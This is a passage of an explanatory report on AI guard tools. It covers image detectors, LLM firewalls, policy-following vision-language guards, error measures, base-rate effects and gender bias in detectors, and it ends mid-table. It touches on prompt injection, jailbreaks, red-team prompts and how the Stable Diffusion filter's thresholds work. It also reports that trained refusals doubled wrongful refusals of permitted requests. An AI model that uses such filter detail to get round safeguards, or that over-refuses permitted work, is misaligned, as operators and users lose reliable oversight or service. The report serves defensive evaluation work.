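# Unsafe-Image Detectors and LLM Firewalls: How Specialised AI Guard Tools Work and What They Catch

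## What guard tools do and how their errors are counted

A guard tool is a program, separate from the AI model it protects, that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and then allows, logs or blocks them. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use these tools to catch sexual imagery, weapons instructions, hate speech and text meant to take control of the model. Unsafe-image detectors check pictures. An LLM firewall is a service or library that sits between users and a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot. It runs several detectors and applies the operator's rules. All of these tools miss some harmful material and stop some harmless material, and they are hard to compare mostly because of how testers count these two errors.

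### Where a guard can stand

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot to find an article on 1930s propaganda, summarise it for a class and draw a poster like the ones in the article. A guard can inspect this exchange at four points. It checks the teacher's prompt before the model acts on it. It checks the retrieved article for prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. It then checks the summary and the generated poster, which may well show a swastika even though the teacher never typed the word.

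NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for the company's guardrail software, lists these positions for text and adds two more. Rules can also steer a conversation over several turns, or check a model's calls to outside tools and what those tools send back. Checks on input and output are the most common.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its published account of the product's safety measures, describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about content policy, then inspects the text and images entering the generator, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it. Blocking a request early avoids the computation of generating an image that nobody will see. The final check can examine the image itself instead of predicting its content from the request.

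### Guard tools and the model's own training

Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests themselves, without any guard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is a rare source that measures what these trained refusals add to the guards. OpenAI took thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get forbidden images out of the system, and replayed them first with the guards alone and then with the chat model's refusals added. With the guards alone, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and accepted permitted requests 94.1% of the time. Adding the trained refusals raised the first figure to 97.1%, which removed about a third of the remaining failures, but lowered the second to 85.6%, which more than doubled wrongful refusals. On prompts chosen to resemble ordinary use, the trained refusals changed either figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

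Because a guard sits outside the model, the two can also fail separately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) can remove its internal safeguards, while controls on the provider's platform can persist. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the guard failed while the models worked as usual. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic did so, a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing,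 and staff who read the other 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Three kinds of safeguard

A narrow detector is a small classifier trained for one task, such as finding nudity in images or prompt injection in text. A guard model is a larger model, either a language model or a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text), fine-tuned to judge content against a list of harm categories or a written policy. A general-purpose judge is an ordinary model, such as a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, that has had no training as a guard. An operator prompts it to decide whether content is harmful.

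Published comparisons often put narrow detectors and guard models in a single "specialised" class and contrast it with general-purpose judges. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) does this in its test of 33 text safeguards. A result for the class may then hold for only one of the two kinds of tool, because a lightweight prompt-injection classifier and an eight-billion-parameter guard model have little in common.

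Some systems fit none of the three definitions well. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, right after answering a user, receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Here a general-purpose model does a guard's work, but it is not separate from the model being monitored.

### Policies, thresholds and actions

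A guard can use a taxonomy or a runtime policy to determine what to stop. A taxonomy is the fixed list of harm categories that the guard learned in training, and adding a category usually means training it again. A runtime policy is a set of written rules that the operator sends with each request and can change at will. The policy printed in *FlowGuard* (2026), a study of safety checks for image generators, allows exceptions to many of its prohibitions, but not to the prohibition on child exploitation. Its nudity rule, for example, forbids explicit or strongly suggestive imagery but permits non-explicit artistic or educational content.

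A general-purpose judge's score always depends on its instructions as well as the model, and the wording of those instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers images that could serve a harmful purpose without looking overtly harmful. On these, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% with instructions that split the judgement into separate conditions. The same change raised the score of Qwen3-VL, a much smaller open model, from 49.8% to 80.4%, which is higher than GPT-5.4's score with the general policy. The researchers wrote the better instructions themselves and tested them on their own benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

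Many guards return a score or a grade, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the tool flags an item. Vendors grade different things. Amazon's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four levels of confidence that content belongs to a harm category, while Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes levels of severity. A mild slur can get a high confidence grade and a low severity grade, so "medium" on one service does not mean the same as "medium" on the other. On Amazon's service, a filter strength of "high" means a low threshold, so the filter blocks even content that the classifier flags with low confidence. Microsoft's default threshold is medium severity for text models and low for image models, so its image filter is stricter by default.

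The operator also decides what happens when the guard flags something. Blocking stops the content at once, but a wrong flag then denies an innocent user an answer. Logging avoids this but lets harmful content through, although staff can act on it later. Operators often begin with logging. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends a "detect mode", in which the guard evaluates traffic without acting on it, so that the operator can look for mistakes before turning on blocking.

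### Measuring the errors

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that a guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. People easily confuse these measures because each is a percentage and sounds like accuracy.

A classifier's detection rate and precision can be far apart. OpenAI built a classifier to recognise photorealistic children in uploaded pictures. In a test that included 1,113 such images, it had a detection rate of 97% and a precision of 80%, so it caught about 1,080 of them and wrongly flagged about 270 other pictures. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to count doubtful cases as children.

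F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either one is low. For this classifier, F1 is about 0.88. F1 weights precision and detection rate equally, which OpenAI clearly did not want here.

Lowering a threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless items. *OVERT* (2025) tested five image generators and found a similar pattern across them, with safer generators also tending to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.898). To describe a detector without choosing one threshold, researchers plot its detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it, called AUC or AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and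 1 for perfect ranking.

A guard's error rate also depends on which cases are counted. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 1.09% of the hostile prompts ended with the user seeing an unsafe image. But the main version of the generator produced a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts, which left the guards nothing to catch. The guards blocked another 21.9%, so they missed nearly 5% of the unsafe cases. OpenAI says it designed the prompts to provoke violations, so these figures don't measure how often unsafe images appear in normal use.

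### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a guard's alarms that are correct depends on its detection rate, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is actually harmful. Suppose a guard with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% screens 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. It catches 950 attacks and also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, or 9,990. About 9% of its 10,940 alarms are therefore correct.

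In general, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*:

precision = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The same guard looks very different as attacks become more common:

| Attacks per 1,000,000 prompts | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.65 |
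| 80,000 (8%) | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89% | 0.92 |
| 500,000 (50%) | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 0.97 |

The bottom row, like a typical benchmark, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. A vendor could truthfully advertise an F1 of 0.97 from such a test, even if ten out of eleven of the tool's alarms are false in actual use. Accuracy is even less useful at the top of the table, where a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

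It is hard to know which row applies. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use, based on earlier collections of chatbot conversations. The share may be far lower for a bank's customer-service assistant and higher for a public chatbot that hobbyists attack for fun.

When attacks are rare, a better detection rate barely improves precision. In the first row, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts precision from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case and also suggests checking only at high-stakes points, such as large money transfers, because attacks make up more of the traffic there and a false alarm is easier to justify.

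Detectors show the same effect when tested. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools that look for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of the traffic and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Another had a higher AUROC, 0.936, but its threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks caught only 68% in the test. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the harmless runs chosen as hard cases, so a published false-positive rate of 1% means little unless the reader knows which harmless items the testers used.

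### Who decides what is harmful

All of these measures require a known right answer for each item, and that answer often depends on the policy. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o images allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context, so blocking the teacher's poster would have been a false alarm. On a children's website that bans the symbols outright, the same block would be a correct detection. The same problem arises in text with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless question wrapped in jailbreak language as harmless, but an operator who wants to stop every jailbreak attempt would count it as an attack.

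People disagree even when they apply the same written policy. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three annotators labelling images from the same category definitions reached only 0.47. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators reached 0.786 on 400 generated images and settled the rest by discussion. The two figures come from different images and slightly different formulas, so they do not show that one team was more careful. But with this much disagreement, a gap of a point or two between guards on such a test may reflect the annotators as much as the guards. Annotator disagreement is less likely to explain larger gaps, such as those between three image checkers that matched the agreed labels on those 400 images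 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time.

Some tests use no human labels. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, but they count a conversation as "potentially harmful" if a stronger classifier flagged it. If that classifier missed a harmful conversation and self-assessment caught it, the result would count as a false positive.

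## Image detectors trained on fixed categories

Five free image detectors appear repeatedly in research on image generators: NudeNet, LAION's NSFW detector, MultiHeaded, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion filter. NSFW, short for "not safe for work", is an internet label for sexual or otherwise offensive material. All five are narrow detectors with categories that their developers fixed in advance, and three of them cover little besides nudity and sex.

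They also work from the picture alone, and none of them receives the user's request or the operator's rules.

### NudeNet

NudeNet locates body parts in an image. The current version, described on notAI-tech's *NudeNet* package page, uses YOLOv8, a common type of network for finding objects in pictures. For each body part it finds, it returns a label, a confidence score and the coordinates of a box around it. The 18 labels include faces, feet, bellies and armpits as well as breasts and genitals, and most body parts have separate labels for "exposed" and "covered".

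These detectors are trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce labels already attached to example pictures. According to an older version of the page, notAI-tech trained its first detector on 12,000 images labelled by people and its second on 160,000 images labelled by software, partly from a classifier's heat maps. Automatic labels are much cheaper, but the new detector can learn the labelling software's mistakes.

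NudeNet returns scored labels rather than a verdict of "unsafe", so its users have to decide which labels count and above what score. Their choices differ widely. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of steering image generators, counts any of nine "exposed" labels at a threshold of 0.6. The nine include feet, bellies and armpits, so a picture can be classed as "inappropriate" for bare feet alone. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false positives at lower values.

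*VisualErase* (2026) tests a method for removing an image generator's ability to produce nudity. At a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 generated images, but a stricter check for recognisable explicit anatomy found none, which suggests that all 36 were false alarms. The true number may be lower, because the researchers designed the stricter check themselves and its result gives their own method a perfect score. But false alarms are a common complaint about NudeNet. *ASCG* (2026) also reports that it can mark swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe.

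A more serious problem with NudeNet is in its dataset, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors. The charity did not search for previously unknown abuse images, so there may be more. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the charity found over 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The download site no longer carries the identified images.

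### Detectors that start from CLIP

The other four detectors all use CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. Its developers trained the two encoders together on over 400 million pictures with their accompanying text to predict which text belonged to which picture. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and image and text embeddings lie in the same space. The embedding of a photograph of a dog is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog" and further from that of "a photo of a revolver".

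Cosine similarity measures this closeness. For an image embedding *x* and a text embedding *z*, it is

cos(*x*, *z*) = (*x* · *z*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*z*‖)

where the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a detector's developer, the attraction of CLIP is that most of the work of describing a picture is already done. What remains is to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable embeddings, and the four detectors do this in different ways.

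LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) is a small neural network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW. LAION released it so that people could filter the very large image datasets it publishes. The network has about 214,000 parameters, judging by the layer sizes in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, which documents a version of it. Nearly all the computation goes into producing the embedding. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports that the training set had about 242,000 examples from LAION's own web data. LAION did not explain how it chose them, but it does say that not all of the examples were labelled by hand.

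MultiHeaded comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), an earlier study by much of the team behind UnsafeBench. It has five separate classifiers, or "heads", that use the same CLIP embedding to detect sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Each head is linear, meaning it multiplies every number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team trained MultiHeaded on only 800 images, all AI-generated.

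Q16 has no classifier on top at all. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, started from two sentences, one for positive images and one for negative ones, and turned them into text embeddings. They then adjusted the numbers in those two embeddings until they separated a set of labelled images as well as possible, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. The finished embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence a person could write. To classify a new picture, Q16 computes its cosine similarity to both, *s*₋ for the negative embedding and *s*₊ for the positive one, and converts them into a probability:

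P(inappropriate) = exp(*s*₋) / (exp(*s*₋) + exp(*s*₊))

The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a psychology collection of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues labelled pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as acceptable. Q16 was over 90% accurate with 60 training images and 96.3% accurate with the full training set of 1,506. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy because they exclude the 1,267 pictures with ratings in between, which were presumably the hardest to judge.

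Q16 learned a very broad category from these ratings. When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs of objects and animals, it flagged 40,501 of them. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. Other flagged images showed swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms, dead animals and people covered in blood. The researchers had built Q16 to help people document datasets, and wanted a person to review what it selected. They advised against using it to remove specific images, partly because it may mostly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the training pictures. Researchers who count every Q16 flag as an unsafe image are therefore using it in a way its developers did not intend.

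### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion is a family of open image generators, and its early versions came with a filter that checks each finished picture. The filter compares the picture's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of a list of sensitive concepts. Its basic rule is to flag the image if its cosine similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. With *t*ᵢ as the threshold for concept *c*ᵢ, the filter blocks the image *x* if

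cos(*x*, *c*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ > 0 for at least one *i*.

In the filter code released by Hugging Face, the company behind the most common software library for running Stable Diffusion, only 17 concepts can block a picture, rather than all 20 as Qu and colleagues describe. The other three are "special care" concepts with their own thresholds. If a picture exceeds one of these thresholds, the code adds 0.01 to the scores it calculates afterwards, including all 17 ordinary ones, which in effect lowers their thresholds by 0.01. The code also rounds each score to three decimal places, so an excess of 0.0004 becomes zero and does not count.

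The following numbers are invented, and the table shows only one concept of each type:

| Image | Similarity to special-care concept (threshold 0.200) | Similarity to ordinary concept (threshold 0.240) | Final score for ordinary concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.234 − 0.240 = −0.006 | Passes |
| B | 0.215 | 0.234 | 0.234 − 0.240 + 0.010 = 0.004 | Blocked |
| C | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 − 0.240 + 0.010 = −0.030 | Passes |

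Images A and B are equally close to the ordinary concept, but B also exceeds the special-care threshold, and the extra 0.01 is enough to block it. Image C is much closer to the special-care concept than B is, but it passes because it is not close enough to an ordinary concept.

When the filter blocks a picture, the user gets a black rectangle and a suggestion to try a different prompt or starting seed. A comment in the code explains how to make the filter stricter. Developers can read the code but not the 17 concepts, because the filter stores them as embeddings without the original words. Leu and colleagues note that nobody had revealed the concepts in detail, although Qu and colleagues give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples.

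### What each detector covers

Different detectors' documentation rarely uses the same categories. To compare the five detectors, Qu and colleagues read their documentation, examined their training data, and matched what they found to the 11 categories of an OpenAI content policy.

| Detector | What it returns | Matching categories |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Body-part labels with scores and boxes (earlier classifier: explicit or not) | Sexual |
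| LAION's NSFW detector | One score from 0 to 1 | Sexual, harassment |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Pass or block | Sexual |
| MultiHeaded | A result for each of five categories | Sexual, violence, shocking, hate, political |
| Q16 | Appropriate or inappropriate | All except sexual and spam |

The match is a judgement about what each detector should be able to recognise, so a tick for Q16 under "political" does not mean that it recognises political images well. Q16 also returns no category, so an operator can't tell from its output whether it flagged a picture because of a weapon, a wound or a spider.

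Researchers often use Q16 and NudeNet together because, as the table shows, Q16 covers most types of harm but not sexual content, the only type NudeNet covers. Q16 did flag some ImageNet pictures with exposed genitals, but its training did not target nudity. *SHIFT* follows the usual rule for the pair and counts an image as inappropriate if either detector flags it. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also uses Q16 as a second signal to complement NudeNet.

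The "either" rule increases both coverage and false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly flags 9.75%. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* avoids this by using NudeNet only on tests for nudity and Q16 only on the others. That works in a laboratory, where the researcher knows what each prompt was meant to produce, but a company screening uploaded pictures doesn't have this information.

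### Limits of the design

How much work it takes to add a category depends on the detector's design. To detect weapons, for example, NudeNet would need many pictures with a box drawn around each weapon. Training a classifier on CLIP embeddings is quick, and Q16's result with 60 images suggests that a crude new category might not need many examples. The Stable Diffusion filter needs only a new text embedding and a threshold, though choosing a sensible threshold still takes some labelled pictures. Getting reliable labels takes the most work. Qu and colleagues trained 11 small classifiers on CLIP embeddings, one for each category in the policy, but they first had to go through 12,932 images by hand.

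Image detectors can also miss threats conveyed by text inside a picture, such as a sexual invitation written over an ordinary photograph. None of the five has a component for reading text. Those based on CLIP have some sensitivity to writing from their training, so Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) slightly overstate the problem in *KidsNanny* when they argue that detectors working only on pixels cannot recognise such threats. Q16, for example, flagged an ImageNet photograph of a pay phone, apparently because of an obscene political slogan on it. The researchers who looked at the picture found nothing else to object to. But a longer or more indirect message is likely to get past all five detectors. The problem affects a modest share of pictures in existing tests. Panchal and colleagues, who sell a competing product that does read text, went through the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's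 sexual category and found 44 whose safety depended mainly on the words in them.

These detectors cannot use context outside the picture. If a medical photograph and a pornographic one show the same body part, NudeNet will return the same label for both. An operator can raise the threshold or ignore some labels, but cannot make the detector account for the website belonging to a hospital.

Detectors trained on photographs also work less well on generated art. In UnsafeBench, the Stable Diffusion filter, LAION's detector and NudeNet all did worse on generated sexual images than on real ones (the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.73), while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. Qu and colleagues grouped the mistakes and found many generated pictures of nudity in an artistic style, and others that were grids of several small pictures. The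 detectors rarely missed realistic nudity in photographs. Training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Stable Diffusion filter has no known training set of its own and still did worse on generated images. Some of the drop may also come from the test, since 69% of the real images in this category were unsafe but only 61% of the generated ones, and F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer.

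### False alarms on pictures of women

In 2024, Leu and colleagues ran ordinary photographs through three detectors: LAION's, the Stable Diffusion filter and an older network that does not use CLIP. They used two collections of pictures of people, one scraped from the web and the other MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. As a control they used 11,685 pictures without people. They treated every picture as safe, so any flag counted as a false positive.

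| Detector | Web photos: women | Web photos: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Older network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's detector flagged women's pictures 28 times as often as men's in the web collection. Many of the flagged pictures showed women playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affected the score centred on women's faces, including in one picture where a man next to the woman wore much less clothing. The Stable Diffusion filter had a far smaller gap, which disappeared on MSCOCO, but it mistakenly reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. It also flagged 9.1% of the web pictures of children, many of them babies in nappies or without clothes.

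All three detectors flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues urge caution about this result because the collections had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people.

The web collection may contain some pictures that could reasonably be called suggestive, and if more of these show women, part of the gap is not an error. This seems unlikely to explain a difference of 18 percentage points, especially since a smaller gap of the same kind appears in MSCOCO. The study does not show which detector is best overall, because the researchers could not measure how many truly explicit images the detectors missed. They had no reliable collection of such images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Filtering could also make a dataset less balanced: Leu and colleagues' web sample has 1.75 pictures of men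 for every picture of a woman, and removing everything that LAION's detector flags would raise this to about 2.1.

Newer detectors may or may not have the same bias. Panchal and colleagues tested several on a control sample of pictures without people, which was the same size as Leu and colleagues' control sample and came from the same collection. Each detector correctly passed about 99% of the pictures. But LAION's detector wrongly flagged only one picture in Leu and colleagues' sample, so a good result on these pictures is almost no evidence of how a detector treats women.

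### Which detectors people still use in 2026

NudeNet is still available, but its development has slowed. piwheels' *nudenet* page lists version 3.4.2, from July 2024, as the latest release, and notAI-tech is seeking new maintainers on its own page because the developer has become busy with other work. NVIDIA's software for preparing training data now includes LAION's detector. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* guide advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold, which is sensible given the results above. The Stable Diffusion filter has become less common. According to a forum thread called *SDXL Safety Checker*, Hugging Face's software for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, does not include a filter, although developers can add the old code themselves. Yahoo has discontinued Open-NSFW, another early detector, but *Open-NSFW 2* is a version that runs on current software.

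Much of the remaining use is in research, where the detectors serve as measuring instruments. A team changes an image generator so that it produces less nudity, then reports how often NudeNet flags the results. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used MultiHeaded as a second classifier, to check that its comparison of image generators did not depend on the first classifier. Flag rates can mislead, however. False alarms make a generator seem less safe than it is, and *ASCG* points out that a generator whose pictures have collapsed into unrecognisable shapes may seem perfectly safe because a detector has nothing to find. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* now calls NudeNet and Q16 "legacy detectors" and reports their results next to those of a vision-language model.

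Several newer detectors have the same basic design as the old ones. Panchal and colleagues compared NudeNet with three of them, from Falconsai, AdamCodd and the stock-image company Freepik, and all four took between 7 and 35 milliseconds per picture on a single graphics card. Freepik's output differs most from the others. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which uses Freepik's detector to measure sexual content in generated images, describes it as a vision transformer (a type of neural network) that grades each picture as neutral, low, medium or high. An operator can choose to block only the higher grades, but the meaning of each grade is fixed in training. Freepik trained the detector on 100,000 images with synthetic labels, and the paper rates it above other public detectors, especially on generated images.

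## Image guards that apply a written policy

A guard built on a vision-language model receives a written policy with each image. A hospital can try to make the guard allow medical photographs by saying so in the policy, which is not possible with NudeNet. The guard returns a verdict, often with a category of harm and a short reason. Developers build these guards by fine-tuning an ordinary vision-language model on many images with correct answers, so that it judges images more reliably and replies in a fixed format that other software can process.

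The operator can change the policy at any time, but current guards follow changed rules only some of the time.

### What the guards receive and return

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google guard with four billion parameters. Each request contains one image and one policy, and the answer must start with "Yes" if the image violates the policy or "No" if it doesn't. Google trained the guard on three policies, covering sexually explicit images, dangerous content, and violence or gore. Operators can write other policies, but Google did not fine-tune the guard for them.

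A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the guard can also return a score. With LL as the logarithm of a word's probability, the score is

(exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*)

where *T* and *α* are adjustable settings. If *T* is 1 and *α* is 0, this is simply the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Raising *α* to 0.1 moves the score towards the middle, to 0.70. The operator can set a threshold on this score, as with a narrow detector.

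*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents two guards, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. For each category, it lists what an image "should not" and "can" contain. The nudity rules, for example, forbid visible genitalia but permit educational content about the human body. The guards return a rating of "Safe" or "Unsafe", a category and a written rationale.

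These rules let the guard make distinctions that Q16 cannot. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it put about 36,000 pictures in its weapons and drugs category but rated only about 11,000 of them unsafe. Q16 had flagged many ordinary pictures of revolvers there.

LlavaGuard generates its rating before its rationale, so the rationale cannot influence the rating. The rationales in its training data came from a model that had already been given the correct rating. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings and 81% of its rationales. A rationale can help a moderator check a decision, but it is weak evidence of how the guard reached that decision.

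*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reversed this order. Its guards, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, write out their reasoning before judging whether the user's request and the AI system's response are harmful. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the 123,000 training samples. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A fully correct answer earns the maximum reward at any length, while a wrong answer loses less if its reasoning is longer, up to a limit. This encourages longer reasoning only where the guard makes mistakes.

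To make the task harder, Liu and colleagues also joined pairs of samples and labelled the result harmful if either part was, so the guard had to find harmful material among harmless material. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to video and audio with 181,000 training samples. Unlike the earlier reward, its reward penalises long reasoning only when both verdicts are correct.

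| Guard | Parameters | Rules in the request | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | One policy at a time | Yes or No, with a score |
| LlavaGuard | 0.5 or 7 billion | Nine categories with editable lists | Rating, category, rationale |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 3 or 7 billion | None | Reasoning, then verdicts on request and response |

GuardReasoner-VL's training instructions contain neither a policy nor a list of categories. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier guards for having fixed categories of harm, but leaving out the list does not let an operator change what counts as harmful, because that is set by training and there is no text to edit.

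### One picture under two policies

Suppose a shop's advertisement shows a smiling adult holding a packet of cannabis sweets. LlavaGuard's default policy forbids images that promote tobacco, alcohol or cannabis, so the advertisement violates it. A licensed shop in a country where cannabis is legal could move cannabis from the "should not" list to the "can" list. The picture is the same, but the correct rating is now the opposite:

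| | Default policy | Shop's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on cannabis | Images should not promote its use | Images can promote its use |
| Correct rating | Unsafe | Safe |
| Category | Weapons or substance abuse | Weapons or substance abuse |
| Reason | The picture advertises cannabis | The policy permits cannabis advertising |

If the adult were also holding up a bottle of whisky, the picture would still violate the shop's policy, because alcohol remains on the "should not" list. The guard therefore has to apply the edited rule exactly, rather than just become more lenient about drugs in general.

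Differences between policies also affect research data. When Google relabelled pictures from UnsafeBench under its own three policies, many no longer counted as unsafe. So few still counted as dangerous or violent that the team reported false-positive rates for those categories instead of F1.

### Why a guard can keep applying its old rules

If every training example comes with the same policy, the model can predict the labels just as well by ignoring the policy text and learning which kinds of picture are labelled "unsafe". This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data closely but does poorly on anything different. The guard may perform very well under its original policy but keep enforcing that policy after the operator has replaced it.

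Helff and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding policy exceptions to the training data. They took unsafe images, changed the policy to permit the violated category, and changed the label to safe. In other examples, they permitted up to three unrelated categories and left the label unchanged. Judging by their published scores, LlavaGuard-7B got about 89% of the exceptions right in a separate test.

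However, every exception in that test reclassifies an unsafe image as safe, so a guard that never flagged anything would get them all right. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard for conversations that include images, caught under 1% of the unsafe images, and its scores imply that it got essentially all the exceptions right. Helff and colleagues partly correct for this by combining the exception rate with ordinary accuracy. But the test still can't show whether a guard would enforce a rule stricter than those it learned.

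Google's tests suggest that LlavaGuard responds to a new policy, though incompletely. On the relabelled UnsafeBench pictures used to test the violence policy, LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 87% of the harmless ones under its own policy and 60% under Google's. ShieldGemma 2, which Google had trained on that policy, wrongly flagged 4%. Google was comparing its own product with a competitor. It also changed the format of the request along with the rules, so the policy may not explain all of LlavaGuard's improvement.

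### Testing guards under five policies

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced SafeEditBench, a benchmark for testing guards under changing rules. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used a Google image editor to make a safe version of each, changing as little as possible. For example, a weapon might become a camera while the rest of the scene stays the same. A guard therefore cannot do well by relying on the general look of a picture.

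People then labelled every image under five policies. L1 permits everything. L2 permits sexually suggestive content but forbids extreme violence, among other things. L3 and L4 are closer to ordinary social norms. L5 forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images count as unsafe under it.

The table's L1 column shows accuracy because no image is unsafe under that policy. The other four columns show F1 as a percentage. QwenGuard is another guard from LlavaGuard's developers, and Qwen2.5-VL is a general-purpose model with no guard training.

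| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
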